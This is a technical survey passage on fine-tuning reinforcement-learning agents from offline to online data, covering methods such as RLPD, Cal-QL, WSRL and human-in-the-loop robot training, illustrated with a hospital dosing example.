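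With half-and-half batches, the program switches to low doses after a few patients, because their results make up half of its training data. But as low doses accumulate, medium doses become rare among the new cases. The estimate for medium then depends mostly on the old charts again, and it rises until the program goes back to prescribing medium. In the long run, about 7 per cent of type A patients get the wrong dose, however much new data arrives. After roughly 3,400 type A patients, this program has made more mistakes in total than the one that pools old and new data.

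The hospital could avoid this by reducing the share of old data over time or by dropping charts from before the change. If the environment hasn't changed, it isn't clear that reducing the share over time is worthwhile. When Yang and colleagues lowered it steadily from 50 to 10 per cent, the average score was 59.0, compared with 62.2 for a constant 10 per cent.

### On real robots

Real robots learn from far fewer trials than simulated ones, so old data are especially valuable for training them. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm because it learns quickly, can easily use earlier data and is simple to debug. Batches split evenly between old and new data remain common. *LAMP* (2026), for example, used batches of 128 steps from human demonstrations and 128 new ones to train a robot hand to open a drawer, pull out a tissue and assemble a box,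 among other tasks. Each task took 20,000 to 40,000 online steps. A fixed policy copied from the demonstrations supplied the basic movements and RLPD learned only corrections to them, so the robot didn't start from random behaviour.

RLPD can still fail if the state leaves out important information. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) compared three versions on a real robot whose sensors gave a poor picture of its situation. After the first 20,000 steps, the version without memory succeeded in under 1 per cent of attempts, while two versions that could remember earlier observations averaged 64 and 79 per cent. All three had the same kind of data, but the robot needed more information than a single observation contained.

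Learning from camera images is also harder. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), RLPD never succeeded on a real robot within a small number of trials, although it came second on a simulated task where it received exact positions. More trials might have helped, but the reason for using old data is to avoid them.

Robots that already have some general skill still fail most of their early attempts at a new task, which creates a different imbalance in the data. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes early success rates of 2 to 5 per cent. Its method keeps a second store for demonstrations and successful new attempts, and draws a fifth of each batch from it so that failures don't crowd out the few successes.

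Other researchers supplement their data with generated data. *WorldSample* (2026) adds steps simulated by a learned model of the robot's surroundings, which cut average training time on real robots from 83 to 64 minutes.

The largest of these experiments, *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), pretrained one policy on recorded data and ran it on 16 two-armed robots. The robots performed eight tasks, including restocking groceries, making tea and mixing cocktails, and some tasks took three to five minutes per attempt. All the robots sent their results, including occasional corrections by people, to a shared store. A central learner trained on these results together with the original dataset, then sent updated policies to the robots. After a few hours of real-world practice, the average success rate reached 95 per cent. A fleet spreads the trials still needed over many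 machines, and the others can learn from one robot's mistake. However, an error in the shared policy also reaches all 16 robots with the next update.

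## Fine-tuning a pretrained agent and the losses at the start

Offline-to-online fine-tuning avoids RLPD's random start, because the agent begins with a pretrained policy and usually a pretrained critic. But the policy's performance often drops at first, and sometimes it never recovers.

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) pretrained three agents on a simulated kitchen task and fine-tuned them without the pretraining data. The success rates of two agents fell to almost zero as soon as online learning began, and stayed there. The paper calls a drop at the start *unlearning* and reserves *forgetting* for damage that further training can hardly repair.

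The environment in these experiments does not change when online training begins, so the policy starts out performing as well as it did at the end of offline training. It then gets worse because its updates rely on the critic's inaccurate value estimates.

### How a wrong critic spoils a good policy

In a simple example, a clinic treats one kind of patient and chooses once per patient between a low and a high dose. The low dose always scores 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, and the high dose always scores 0.40. The patient charts contain only low doses. Because no dose can score above 1, the high dose could beat the low one by at most 0.05. The clinic accepts any result within 0.05 of the best, so it has no reason to try the high dose.

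The pretrained program gives the dose that its critic rates higher, but at random, one time in twenty, it gives the other dose. After each patient, the critic moves its estimate for the dose given halfway towards the score.

| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Estimates of a very pessimistic critic | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Estimates of a critic that overrates the untried dose | 0.95 | 1.60 |

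The pessimistic critic ranks the doses correctly, so the program starts with the right policy. If the first patient gets the low dose, the estimate for that dose rises to 0.575 and the program keeps the right policy. But if the first patient gets the high dose, its estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.225, above the low dose's 0.20, and the program switches to the high dose. It then gives the low dose again only by chance, after 19 more patients on average, and loses about 11 points over the episode.

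With the other critic, the program gives the high dose from the start. The estimate falls to 1.00 after one patient and to 0.70 after two. The program then goes back to the low dose, having lost 1.1 points.

Overrating a dose is corrected quickly because the program gives that dose, while underrating a good dose lasts longer because the program stops giving it. However, the overrating critic misleads the program every time, and the pessimistic critic does so only when the high dose comes first. Across 1,000 groups of patients like this one, the overrating critic would cause about 2,000 high doses, two in each group, and the pessimistic critic about 1,000, all in about 50 of the groups.

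All of these trials are avoidable exploration, though each carries the same risk for the patient as a trial that closes a coverage gap.

In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found the first kind of error in conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used pessimistic method. They pretrained agents with four offline methods on a simulated task that involved using camera images to pick up an object. All four agents began fine-tuning at about half the maximum score. Three then improved slowly, but the CQL agent lost most of its skill and took many trials to regain it. It recovered while its estimates were rising to the scale of real rewards.

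### AWAC and IQL

Two earlier methods guard against the second kind of error, overrated untried actions. AWAC (Nair et al., 2020) trains the policy to imitate the actions in its data and gives more weight to those the critic rates above average. The weight is $\exp(A/\lambda)$, where $A$ is the critic's estimate of how much better than average the action is and $\lambda$ is a constant. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, an action rated 0.2 points above average counts about seven times as much as an average one. Untried actions aren't in the data, so the policy can't imitate them, however highly the critic rates them.

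Implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Kostrikov and colleagues, extends this caution to the critic. The standard Q-learning target uses the critic's highest estimate for any action in the next state. IQL replaces this with an estimate of the value of the better recorded actions in that state, so the critic's values for unrecorded actions never enter the target.

AWAC and IQL are stable online but learn slowly, both for the same reason. New actions enter the data only through the policy's randomness, and the policy then shifts towards them by imitation. On the 11 simulated tasks that Nakamoto and colleagues used, online training raised AWAC's average score from 16 to 20 and IQL's from 50 to 69, out of 100.

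### Cal-QL's lower limit on pessimism

CQL adds the following term to the critic's ordinary training error:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

Minimizing this term lowers the value estimates for actions that the current policy $\pi$ would choose and raises those for recorded actions. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly it does so. This keeps the policy from favoring untried actions, but the estimates can fall far below the return of any real policy.

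Cal-QL changes one line of this. In the first expectation, it replaces $Q(s,a)$ with

$$\max\left(Q(s,a),\, V^{\mu}(s)\right),$$

where $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the value of a reference policy, normally the behaviour policy. Once an estimate is below $V^\mu$, lowering it further no longer reduces the term, so the downward pressure stops. For a hospital, $V^\mu$ would be the reward that the doctors' patients went on to collect from that state, which the program can add up from the charts. Nakamoto and colleagues call a critic *calibrated* if its average estimate for the learned policy is at least $V^\mu$ in every recorded state. It can still be pessimistic about the learned policy, as long as that policy is better than the doctors'.

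In the two-dose example, the doctors always gave the low dose, so $V^\mu$ is 0.95 and the estimate for the low dose starts at about that level. A high dose that scores 0.40 no longer looks better. This protection is weaker when the doctors' average result is lower. If they had mixed several doses and averaged 0.50, the estimate for the low dose could be as low as 0.50, and the program could still switch from a dose worth 0.95 to one worth 0.70.

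The two-part split of the shortfall from the analysis of Hy-Q shows why Cal-QL needs both calibration and pessimism. Calibration limits how far the critic's prediction falls below the value of the best policy, $V^\star$, and pessimism limits how far it exceeds what the current policy earns. For an idealised version of Cal-QL, Nakamoto and colleagues derive a bound on the regret over $K$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors:

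$$\min\left\{C_\mu H\sqrt{dK\log|\mathcal F|},\;\; K\left(V^\star - V^\mu\right) + H\sqrt{d_\mu K\log|\mathcal F|}\right\}$$

The first expression has the same form as Hy-Q's guarantee, but its coverage coefficient $C_\mu$ is never larger than Hy-Q's because it is taken over calibrated critics only. The bilinear rank of those critics is $d_\mu$. The second expression has no coverage coefficient, but it grows in every episode by the reference policy's shortfall, so it is useful only if the old doctors were nearly optimal.

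Cal-QL had the best final score on nine of the 11 tasks. Regret in the table is averaged over all of fine-tuning, and 1 is the worst possible value.

| Method | Score before | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 16 | 20 | 0.82 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL, then an ordinary online algorithm | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

In the fourth row, the learner dropped pessimism as soon as it went online, and its score on one kitchen task fell from 71 to 0.

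A smaller experiment comes closest to isolating avoidable exploration. Nakamoto and colleagues recorded a scripted controller that always walked a simulated four-legged robot from the same starting point to the same goal in a maze. After pretraining on this narrow dataset, the CQL agent lost its skill at the start of fine-tuning and did not recover, while the Cal-QL agent's performance did not drop. Both methods used the same data and maze, so gaps in the data's coverage can't explain why only CQL got worse. On a diverse dataset from the same maze, the two methods did equally well because CQL's value estimates were already on the right scale.

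### When the old data are gone

Cal-QL normally keeps training on the old data. When Zhou and colleagues trained it without that data in their kitchen experiment, its performance also dropped. It was the only agent that recovered, but it hardly improved on its pretrained level.

Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to the way a critic learns from its own estimates. Suppose a patient on day six of ten would actually collect 4.75 more points, 0.95 on each remaining day. The program's dose leads to a day-seven state slightly different from those in the charts. A pessimistic critic gives unfamiliar states low estimates, say 1.0 where the true value is 3.8. The training target for day six is then 0.95 plus 1.0, or 1.95, so the critic lowers its estimate for a dose that was right. The lower estimate for day six then reduces the target for day five, and so on back through the earlier days. Zhou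 and colleagues call this a downward spiral. By the time the estimates recover, the policy trained on them has moved away from its pretrained behavior.

The critic's ordinary training error does not show whether its error on old data is growing. When Zhou and colleagues reduced the share of old data from 25 per cent to zero, the error on new data stayed small, but the error on the old data, which they measured but did not train on, grew sharply.

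Their remedy, WSRL (Warm Start Reinforcement Learning), begins with 5,000 online steps in which the pretrained policy collects data for the replay buffer and nothing is updated. WSRL then trains with an ordinary online algorithm without pessimism, using RLPD's ten critics and layer normalisation, and four critic updates per step. It no longer uses the offline data. Because the warm-up data come from the pretrained policy, they resemble the offline data, and the critic's estimates for them are less pessimistic.

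Several tests support this explanation. Filling the buffer with random actions helped little more than leaving it empty, so the benefit doesn't come just from having more data. Steps from the old dataset also worked less well than the same number of new ones. A warm-up of 1,000 steps was sometimes too short for stable learning, and one of 20,000 slowed later improvement on a kitchen task. Another advantage for a hospital is that the warm-up doesn't deliberately try anything new, since the first 500 patients would get the treatment the pretrained program already recommends.

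On a real robot arm inserting a plastic block into a frame, WSRL raised the success rate from 13 to 20 out of 20 attempts in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. SERL, the robot software built on RLPD, had the same 17,000 recorded steps, but after 50 minutes it failed all 20 attempts. This comparison covers a single task, and the recorded steps came from an earlier online training run.

WSRL's performance still dips after the warm-up, though it recovers faster than the older methods. Zhou and colleagues tried to prevent the dip by holding the policy fixed for 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the critic adjusted, but performance still dipped as soon as the policy could change. They argue that no method that fine-tunes without the old data can avoid a dip in every environment, because in some environments a tiny change in the action can sharply reduce the reward. This argument doesn't apply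 to keeping the pretrained policy unchanged, which avoids the dip but also prevents the policy from improving.

The policy can also fail when the critic is not at fault. Many recent agents contain a model that imitates the recorded behaviour and proposes actions, from which the critic selects. Islam and colleagues found that if this model keeps training after the old data are gone, it imitates the agent's own recent actions and its proposals quickly lose their variety. The critic then has fewer kinds of action to choose from, and learning stalls. In the clinic, the model would at first propose doses typical of many doctors, but eventually only those the program itself had just given. Freezing the model after pretraining substantially improved three methods across seven groups of simulated tasks. In this failure the agent explores too little, so a remedy that only makes it more cautious would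 not help.

### Staying close to the policy or to the data

WSRL keeps the pretrained policy and discards the data, whereas RLPD does the reverse. Each beats the other by a wide margin on some tasks. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* predicts which will do better by comparing the average reward in the dataset with the average reward of the pretrained policy. The method that stays close to whichever has the higher average should do better. If the two averages are about equal, the choice should make little difference.

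In one simulated task, a robot hand has to move a ball to a target. The recorded attempts all succeed, but the policy that Cal-QL learns from them succeeds only 1 per cent of the time. Here the data are more useful than the pretrained policy, and RLPD outperforms WSRL. In a large maze, only about 10 per cent of the recorded attempts reach the goal, while the pretrained policy reaches it about 25 per cent of the time, and WSRL does better.

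The test of this rule covered 21 datasets and three pretraining methods, for a total of 63 settings with ten runs each. In each setting, it compared the better of two policy-centred methods with the better of two data-centred ones.

| Stronger source before fine-tuning | Settings | Prediction right | Prediction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy | 32 | 24 | 2 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 | – |
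| Dataset | 23 | 19 | 1 |
| Total | 63 | 45 | 3 |

In the other 15 settings, the rule either predicted a winner where there was no clear difference or predicted no clear difference where there was a winner. Always predicting a win for the policy-centred methods would have been right 27 times, so the rule is informative. A hospital would find it harder to apply. It can compute the doctors' average from the charts, but to learn the pretrained program's average it must either treat patients with the program or estimate the average from the charts, with the small effective sample sizes that Gottesman and colleagues and Rhee encountered.

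The next table shows the initial drop and the gain in the same experiments, for the 32 settings in which the pretrained policy was stronger than the data. A score of 1 corresponds roughly to an expert. The drop is the pretrained policy's score minus the lowest score in the first 50,000 steps, and the gain is the best score within 500,000 steps minus the pretrained policy's score.

| Added to plain fine-tuning | Drop | Gain |
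|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Warm-up of 5,000 steps | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Old data in half of each batch | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Old data, with all networks reset | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| The penalties used in pretraining | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Old data and the penalties | 0.07 | 0.27 |

Results vary widely between the settings in these averages, and using the lowest of several noisy test scores somewhat exaggerates the drop. Even so, the warm-up alone hardly reduces the drop. Its benefit comes afterwards, and other components of WSRL may account for part of the method's success.

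The most cautious combination removes four-fifths of the drop but gives up more than a third of the gain, so some of the trials it prevents were useful, at least with these methods. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes the same tension in CQL, where dropping the old data can cause an early collapse and keeping the pessimistic term online can lower the final success rate. Its method drops the old data and adds a penalty for departing from what the agent learned in pretraining.

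#### How long the losses last

Whether fine-tuning helps also depends on how many trials are available. Su and colleagues fine-tuned their offline-trained policies for another 400,000 or 450,000 steps. With IQL, the average score fell in nearly all of their 12 environments. Three of these involve walking or hopping robots, each tested with two ways of preparing the data. IQL lowered the score in five of these six comparisons, in the worst case from 92.5 to 63.5 on a scale where an ordinary online learner ends at 100.

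These starting policies were hard to beat, because Su and colleagues had picked each one as the best of several checkpoints. The loss was also temporary for the hopping robot, whose score fell sharply, recovered and finally rose above its starting level when they extended its training to a million steps. Earlier studies had reported that IQL improves its policies over a million steps of fine-tuning, and that finding and the early losses can both be right.

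Cal-QL raised the score in half of the 24 comparisons, but from a weaker start. For the hopping robot, its pretrained policy scored 54, while IQL's scored 108 on the same kind of data. Su and colleagues attribute the weaker start to pessimistic methods making poor use of datasets in which a few attempts are far better than the rest.

A newer method recovers much sooner. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses 24 runs, in which the median time to return to the pretrained level was 12,000 online steps and the slowest run took 38,000. If each step is one daily dose, 12,000 steps are 1,200 ten-day treatments. The paper recommends keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying large updates. All these figures measure reward, so they don't show how many safety violations occurred during the drop.

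### What a pretrained critic is worth

If a bad critic causes so much of the trouble, it may be better to keep the pretrained policy and throw the critic away. The worst-case theorem by Li and Zhang points in that direction, since a critic that is nearly right everywhere may save no online trials when the goal is finer than the critic's error. Their positive result requires a critic that is either exactly right or wrong by at least $\beta$. It also uses $\rho$, the largest probability, on any day and under any policy, of reaching a combination where the critic is wrong. Their bound on the number of online episodes is then a fraction

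$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\beta} + \rho,\; 1\right)$$

of the bound for a comparable algorithm that starts without a critic.

Suppose the critic is exactly right about every dose in the clinic's log but gives a score of zero to the doses that type B patients never received, whose true scores are at least 0.5. Then $\beta$ is 0.5, and $\rho$ is 0.05 because one patient in twenty is type B. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the fraction is 0.02 plus 0.05, or 7 per cent. A critic saves the most when, as here, its errors are confined to the coverage gap.

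The $\epsilon/\beta$ part comes from checking the critic's estimates. The algorithm accepts the critic's estimate for a dose only after new results have narrowed the plausible range to within $\beta/2$ of it, so it must run some trials even where the critic is right. It also needs $\beta$ as an input, which the log doesn't contain. If the critic deviates by up to $\tau$ from one that meets the condition, the bound on regret grows by about $H\tau$ per episode, and further episodes don't reduce this increase. For a ten-day treatment and $\tau = 0.01$, the increase is about 0.1 points per patient. In a small simulated problem that met the condition, the algorithm's regret was 15.6 per cent lower than that of the standard optimistic method.

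Results with neural networks are mixed on the critic's value. When Zhou and colleagues removed parts of WSRL, they found that starting from the pretrained policy was crucial on the kitchen tasks. The pretrained critic sped up learning in the mazes, where the records cover almost every location, but did not help in some other domains with narrower records.

Dong and colleagues used six simulated manipulation tasks to test whether pretraining the critic helps fine-tuning. They compared two agents that started from the same policy, trained by imitation on 10 to 100 expert demonstrations. One agent had a critic pretrained on the demonstrations, and the other had a critic with random weights. The pretrained critic helped little or not at all, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Any early advantage it gave disappeared as training went on.

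Their explanation is that the pretrained critic estimates the reward to expect if the pretrained policy continues to act, whereas fine-tuning requires estimates of which actions are best for the improved policy. To check this, they trained a policy to a success rate near 100 per cent and fitted a critic to it as well as they could. Even this critic ranked actions differently from critics that had learned online. Expert demonstrations also contain few alternative actions to compare. A critic trained on a single policy's attempts gave nearly the same estimate to every action in a given state, so it could be used to judge how promising the state was but not to choose an action.

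Dong and colleagues therefore train several policies on the same demonstrations, let each of them act, and pretrain the critic on the pooled results. This improved fine-tuning by 26 per cent on average compared with pretraining the critic in the usual way. The method requires between 20 and 200 additional attempts per task. Between 10 and 30 per cent of these fail, and the failures supply part of what the expert demonstrations lacked.

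In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) skip critic training in the offline phase. Their agent first learns only to imitate. Before it goes online, it gets a new critic, which trains briefly on the old data, for 0.5 per cent of all training steps in their experiments. They tested this change with four existing methods on eight groups of simulated manipulation tasks, and the results generally matched or exceeded those of the usual procedure. On one puzzle task, one method's final success rate rose from under 40 per cent to about 70 per cent, while on three simpler tasks most differences were small.

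They attribute the losses at the start to the old critic's low estimates. Most recorded attempts in these datasets fail, and long training spreads the low rewards to the estimates for every state, which stay low during fine-tuning. They illustrate this in a grid of 16 squares, where the fresh critic is more accurate throughout. But they deliberately built a mismatch between the data and the true values into the grid, so the example shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

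Both studies keep the old data during fine-tuning, so a fresh critic can relearn from them whatever the discarded one knew, and computing time is easier to come by than trials. Their results therefore don't show that the information in a critic is worthless. Dong and colleagues also limit the damage an untrained critic can do by letting their agent make only slight changes to the action the imitating policy proposes. A hospital that still has its charts and keeps the program's doses near the doctors' can probably replace its critic at little risk. For a hospital that has deleted its charts, the best evidence comes from WSRL, where the old critic was most useful after pretraining on broad records.

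## Exploring in simulation, under supervision or by a fixed plan

The learners described so far choose their own trials and run them in the real environment, but coverage gaps can be filled in other ways. A hospital could approve a complete testing plan in advance, have the program practice in a simulator, let a doctor overrule it at any moment, or allow it only small changes to the usual doses. Each arrangement suits some gaps better than others, and each can introduce its own errors.

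### A plan fixed in advance

Most online algorithms keep changing their policy as results arrive. To keep regret near the minimum, a learner has to change policy at least on the order of $HSA$ times. With ten days, 20 states and ten treatments, a hospital that reviews every new policy before use would have to review about 2,000 of them. Zhang and Zanette (2023), in *Policy Finetuning in Reinforcement Learning via Design of Experiments using Offline Data*, therefore asked whether a learner can design a single exploration policy from old records, run it unchanged and do all its learning at the end.

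Without records this is hopeless in the worst case, because the number of episodes grows exponentially. Records help by showing how to get from one state to another. The algorithm counts how often each transition (a state, an action and the state that followed) appears in the records, and trusts those that appear at least

$$\Phi = 6H^2\log\frac{12HS^2A}{\delta}$$

times. From the trusted transitions it builds a map of the problem, on which every other transition leads to a dead end with no further reward. It then sends simulated patients through the map, with a bonus for combinations that earlier simulated patients rarely visited. Each simulated patient yields a slightly different policy, and the exploration policy picks one of these at random for each real patient. When the real trials are over, the algorithm uses their results to update the probabilities on the map and computes the best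 policy for whatever reward the hospital specifies. The bonus is a form of optimism, and the dead ends are a form of pessimism that keeps the plan in territory the records describe.

After on the order of $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ real episodes, the final policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best policy on the map. If the records are rich enough to make every transition trusted, the map covers the whole problem. No method that must work for every possible reward then needs fewer episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, even if it adapts. Within the map, fixing the plan therefore adds at most logarithmic factors to the number of episodes the hospital needs.

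The plan works best where data are scarce. The records have to show how to reach a dose, but they don't have to establish how good it is, so the threshold $\Phi$ doesn't depend on $\epsilon$. The threshold is still high, at about 9,600 records per transition in the example with 20 states, ten treatments and $\delta = 0.05$. Forty thousand ten-day charts contain 400,000 steps, so at most 41 of the 4,000 possible transitions could meet it.

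The method mostly does not fill true gaps in the offline data. If no type B patient ever received the high dose, that dose leads to a dead end on the map. The plan will still include some trials of it, because the bonus applies to any rarely visited combination, but the final computation ignores what happens afterwards. In a ten-day treatment, a better dose on day one would get no credit for its effects on days two to ten. A reviewer could probably remove such trials from the plan with little effect on the result.

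The plan also doesn't adjust to reward, so it keeps giving a dose after the first ten patients have done badly on it, unless a person steps in. Inspecting the plan beforehand helps only with dangers that the inspectors already know about.

### Learning in a simulator where to look

Practitioners usually train a policy in a simulator and then run it in the real world. If the simulator's transition probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ for every state and action, the policy that is best in the simulator falls short of the best real-world policy by at most $2H^2\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$. For a ten-day treatment and an error of 1 per cent, this bound allows a loss of two points out of ten.

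Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, showed that a simulator too inaccurate to produce a good policy can still be used to train a policy for exploring. In their example, the learner chooses between two actions at each of $H$ steps. The simulator is wrong about a single transition near the end, which the learner reaches only by taking the first action every time. Always taking the first action is the best policy in reality, but the simulator's best policy always takes the second. A learner that starts from the simulator's policy and adds random deviations needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes to discover the error, about a million for 20 steps. A policy trained in the simulator to reach as many different situations as possible finds that transition quickly, because simulator and reality agree up to that point.

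Their algorithm spends half of its real episodes on such exploration policies. It follows each one up to some step and then acts at random, because a policy that reaches everything in the simulator can still miss something in reality. The random stretch can be short, so the number of episodes needed doesn't become exponential again. The learner then fits a critic to the results and uses the remaining episodes to compare its new policy with the simulator's, keeping whichever does better.

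The theorem promises any desired precision, with a number of episodes that is only polynomial in $H$, as long as

$$\epsilon_{\text{sim}} \le \frac{\lambda}{64\,dHA^3}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $\lambda$, which is at most $1/d$, measures how easily a policy can reach the least accessible of them in the simulator. For a ten-day treatment with two states and two doses, $d$ is 4 and the simulator's error must be below about 0.000012. A policy copied straight from such a simulator would lose at most 0.0024 points, which is so little that few hospitals would need the rest of the algorithm. The bound on real episodes grows with $d^2H^{16}/\epsilon^8$ and is equally impractical. The theorem establishes that exploration can transfer where a finished policy doesn't, but the case for using the method in practice rests on experiments.

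In the main experiment, a robot arm had to push a puck from the centre of a table to the edge. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained 15 exploration policies for 20 million simulated steps, rewarding each for doing the task and for behaving differently from the others. None of the policies trained to solve the task in simulation worked on the real robot. Fine-tuning one of these policies on its own real attempts failed in all six runs, whereas adding data from the exploration policies led to success in all six. The exploration policies hit the puck more often, which gave the learner useful data.

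This approach helps most with states that are hard to reach. Random noise would almost never produce the first section's four high doses in a row, but a policy trained in a simulator can easily produce them. Real patients still receive those doses, however, and if the simulator doesn't represent the harm, an exploration policy trained for variety will also try harmful sequences. The method also assumes that only the simulator's transition probabilities are wrong, so it doesn't address camera images that look different from real ones.

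A model learned from data can replace a hand-built simulator, as in WorldSample, the robot system described earlier. But a model learned only from the clinic's log must extrapolate across the coverage gap to predict what the high dose does to type B patients, whereas a hand-built simulator can include pharmacology that the log lacks.

### A person who can take over

In robotics, the most successful way to make early trials less wasteful has been to let a person correct the robot while it practises. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system built on RLPD. It starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and an image classifier that recognises success. An operator watches the robot and can take control at any step with a hand-held device. The corrections go into both the store of demonstrations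 and the store of new data, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. Each training batch draws half its steps from each store, so each correction is sampled more often than each of the robot's own actions.

The trained robot succeeded in 100 out of 100 attempts on all 12 individual tasks, which included inserting a memory card and using two arms to fit a car dashboard panel. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training, but threading a timing belt onto pulleys took six. Policies trained by imitation, in most cases with a similar amount of human help, had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent and took almost twice as long per attempt. In the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plotted interventions, the share of time under human control fell to zero during training.

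They ran a closer comparison on three of the tasks, with success rates in per cent:

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| Adjustments to a fixed imitation policy | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| HIL-SERL | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the first two tasks, live corrections achieved what ten times the usual number of demonstrations could not. The demonstrations showed the task going well, but the robot needed to know what to do after its own mistakes. Supervision therefore helps in states that a policy reaches only by making mistakes, as long as the supervisor knows how to recover from them. It helps less with the high dose, because the doctor who would correct the program never prescribes that dose and would overrule the trial that could provide the missing data.

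In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They fine-tuned it on eight tasks, such as flipping an egg and plugging in a string of lights. If the model couldn't already do a task, they first trained it on demonstrations until it succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. After an average of 19.1 minutes of online data, it succeeded in all 30 attempts at every task. This is remarkably fast, but 30 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent, and even 100 in a row would be compatible with a rate of about 3 per cent.

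A human operator can't always react in time to correct a robot. When HIL-SERL trained a robot to knock a block out of a wooden tower with a whip, Luo and colleagues relied on 30 demonstrations because correcting the motion was impractical. In tasks involving contact, a low-level controller also limited the robot's movements so that the robot could try random actions without breaking things, and the computer it assembled started up afterwards.

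#### What corrections do to the critic

Suppose the program gives a patient the wrong dose on day three, a doctor corrects it on day four, and the patient stays in the safe range until day ten. The critic raises its estimate for the wrong dose because a good outcome followed. The higher estimate is justified only if the program could have made the doctor's correction itself. Luo and colleagues warn that long interventions ending in success inflate the critic's estimates and can make training unstable, especially early on. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes the same effect for mistakes a robot makes before a rescue, and *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) traces it to methods that treat every step of a rescued attempt alike.

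The corrections can also be poor. *ROVE* (2026) reports that people steering humanoid robots often give hesitant or wrong corrections, because controlling a whole body and two hands at once is hard. A method that treats these corrections as expert behaviour will copy their flaws.

Like the careful doctors' records from the clinic, data collected under good supervision also lack examples of the harm that was prevented. When an operator takes over just before a collision, the data show a near-collision followed by success. The takeover is still evidence, though, if the system records it. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of interventions to adjust the reward, so the robot can learn which situations made a person step in.

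### Small changes to a pretrained policy

Another way to restrict exploration is to let the learner make only small changes to a pretrained policy's actions. In *EXPO-FT*, the pretrained model outputs an action $a$ and a small second network outputs a change $\hat a$, with each component limited to the range from $-\beta$ to $\beta$. The critic estimates the value of several original and edited actions, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimate. If the action were a drug dose, with a model output of 5 milligrams and a $\beta$ of 0.5, the patient would get between 4.5 and 5.5 milligrams.

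*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network that receives the large model's proposed movement and learns to improve on it. The network is penalised for moving away from the proposal, whereas *EXPO-FT* sets a hard limit. With minutes to a few hours of practice, this method raised the success rate on a difficult screw-insertion task from 20 to 65 per cent and made the hardest parts of some tasks up to three times as fast.

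The right limit on a robot's movement may differ by direction. People correcting a robot may agree closely on its height above a socket but vary widely in how they approach the socket from the side. *BEE* (2026) trains a model to predict both the correction and its variability, and restricts the robot most tightly in the directions where corrections are consistent. It succeeded in 91.2 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 57.5 per cent for *RL Token*, and needed the fewest interventions on the real-robot tasks.

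Limited changes are enough when the pretrained policy is nearly right. Dong and colleagues, studying pretrained critics, found that the pretrained policy might already have chosen a fair share of the best actions after fine-tuning, although they measured this on a policy that succeeded almost every time. The table above covers weaker starting policies. Adjusting a fixed imitation policy worked for flipping an object, where imitation alone succeeded 46 per cent of the time, but failed completely on the memory card and the dashboard, where imitation reached 12 and 35 per cent. Three tasks are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern fits the decision in *EXPO-FT* to begin at about 40 per cent success.

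These methods therefore suit situations where data is thin but which are close to what the records already cover, such as the last millimetre of an insertion. They can't find a treatment that is very different from the current one. If the best dose is 8 milligrams, a program confined to doses between 4.5 and 5.5 milligrams will choose 5.5 at most.

Limiting a robot's actions also only weakly limits their consequences. A tiny change can make the robot miss a socket, and small changes add up. If a robot's commands set the speed of its hand, an edit of one centimetre per second held for ten seconds shifts the hand ten centimetres. *RL Token* and *Res-HIL* freeze the pretrained model, but *EXPO-FT* keeps training it during practice, so the permitted range moves with the model. After many updates, the robot may do things the original model would never have proposed.

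### Choosing which policies get the trials

A hospital that trains a program offline will usually end up with several versions, because the result depends on the algorithm and its settings. It must then choose which to try on patients. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, using 16 pretrained policies for each of 16 datasets from simulated walking robots. In their scoring, 100 is the best result obtainable with perfect foresight from the same candidates and budget.

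| Use of the budget | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None: take the policy with the best offline estimate | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tune that policy | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Test all 16 equally and take the best | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Adaptive selection and fine-tuning | 85.0 | 82.6 |

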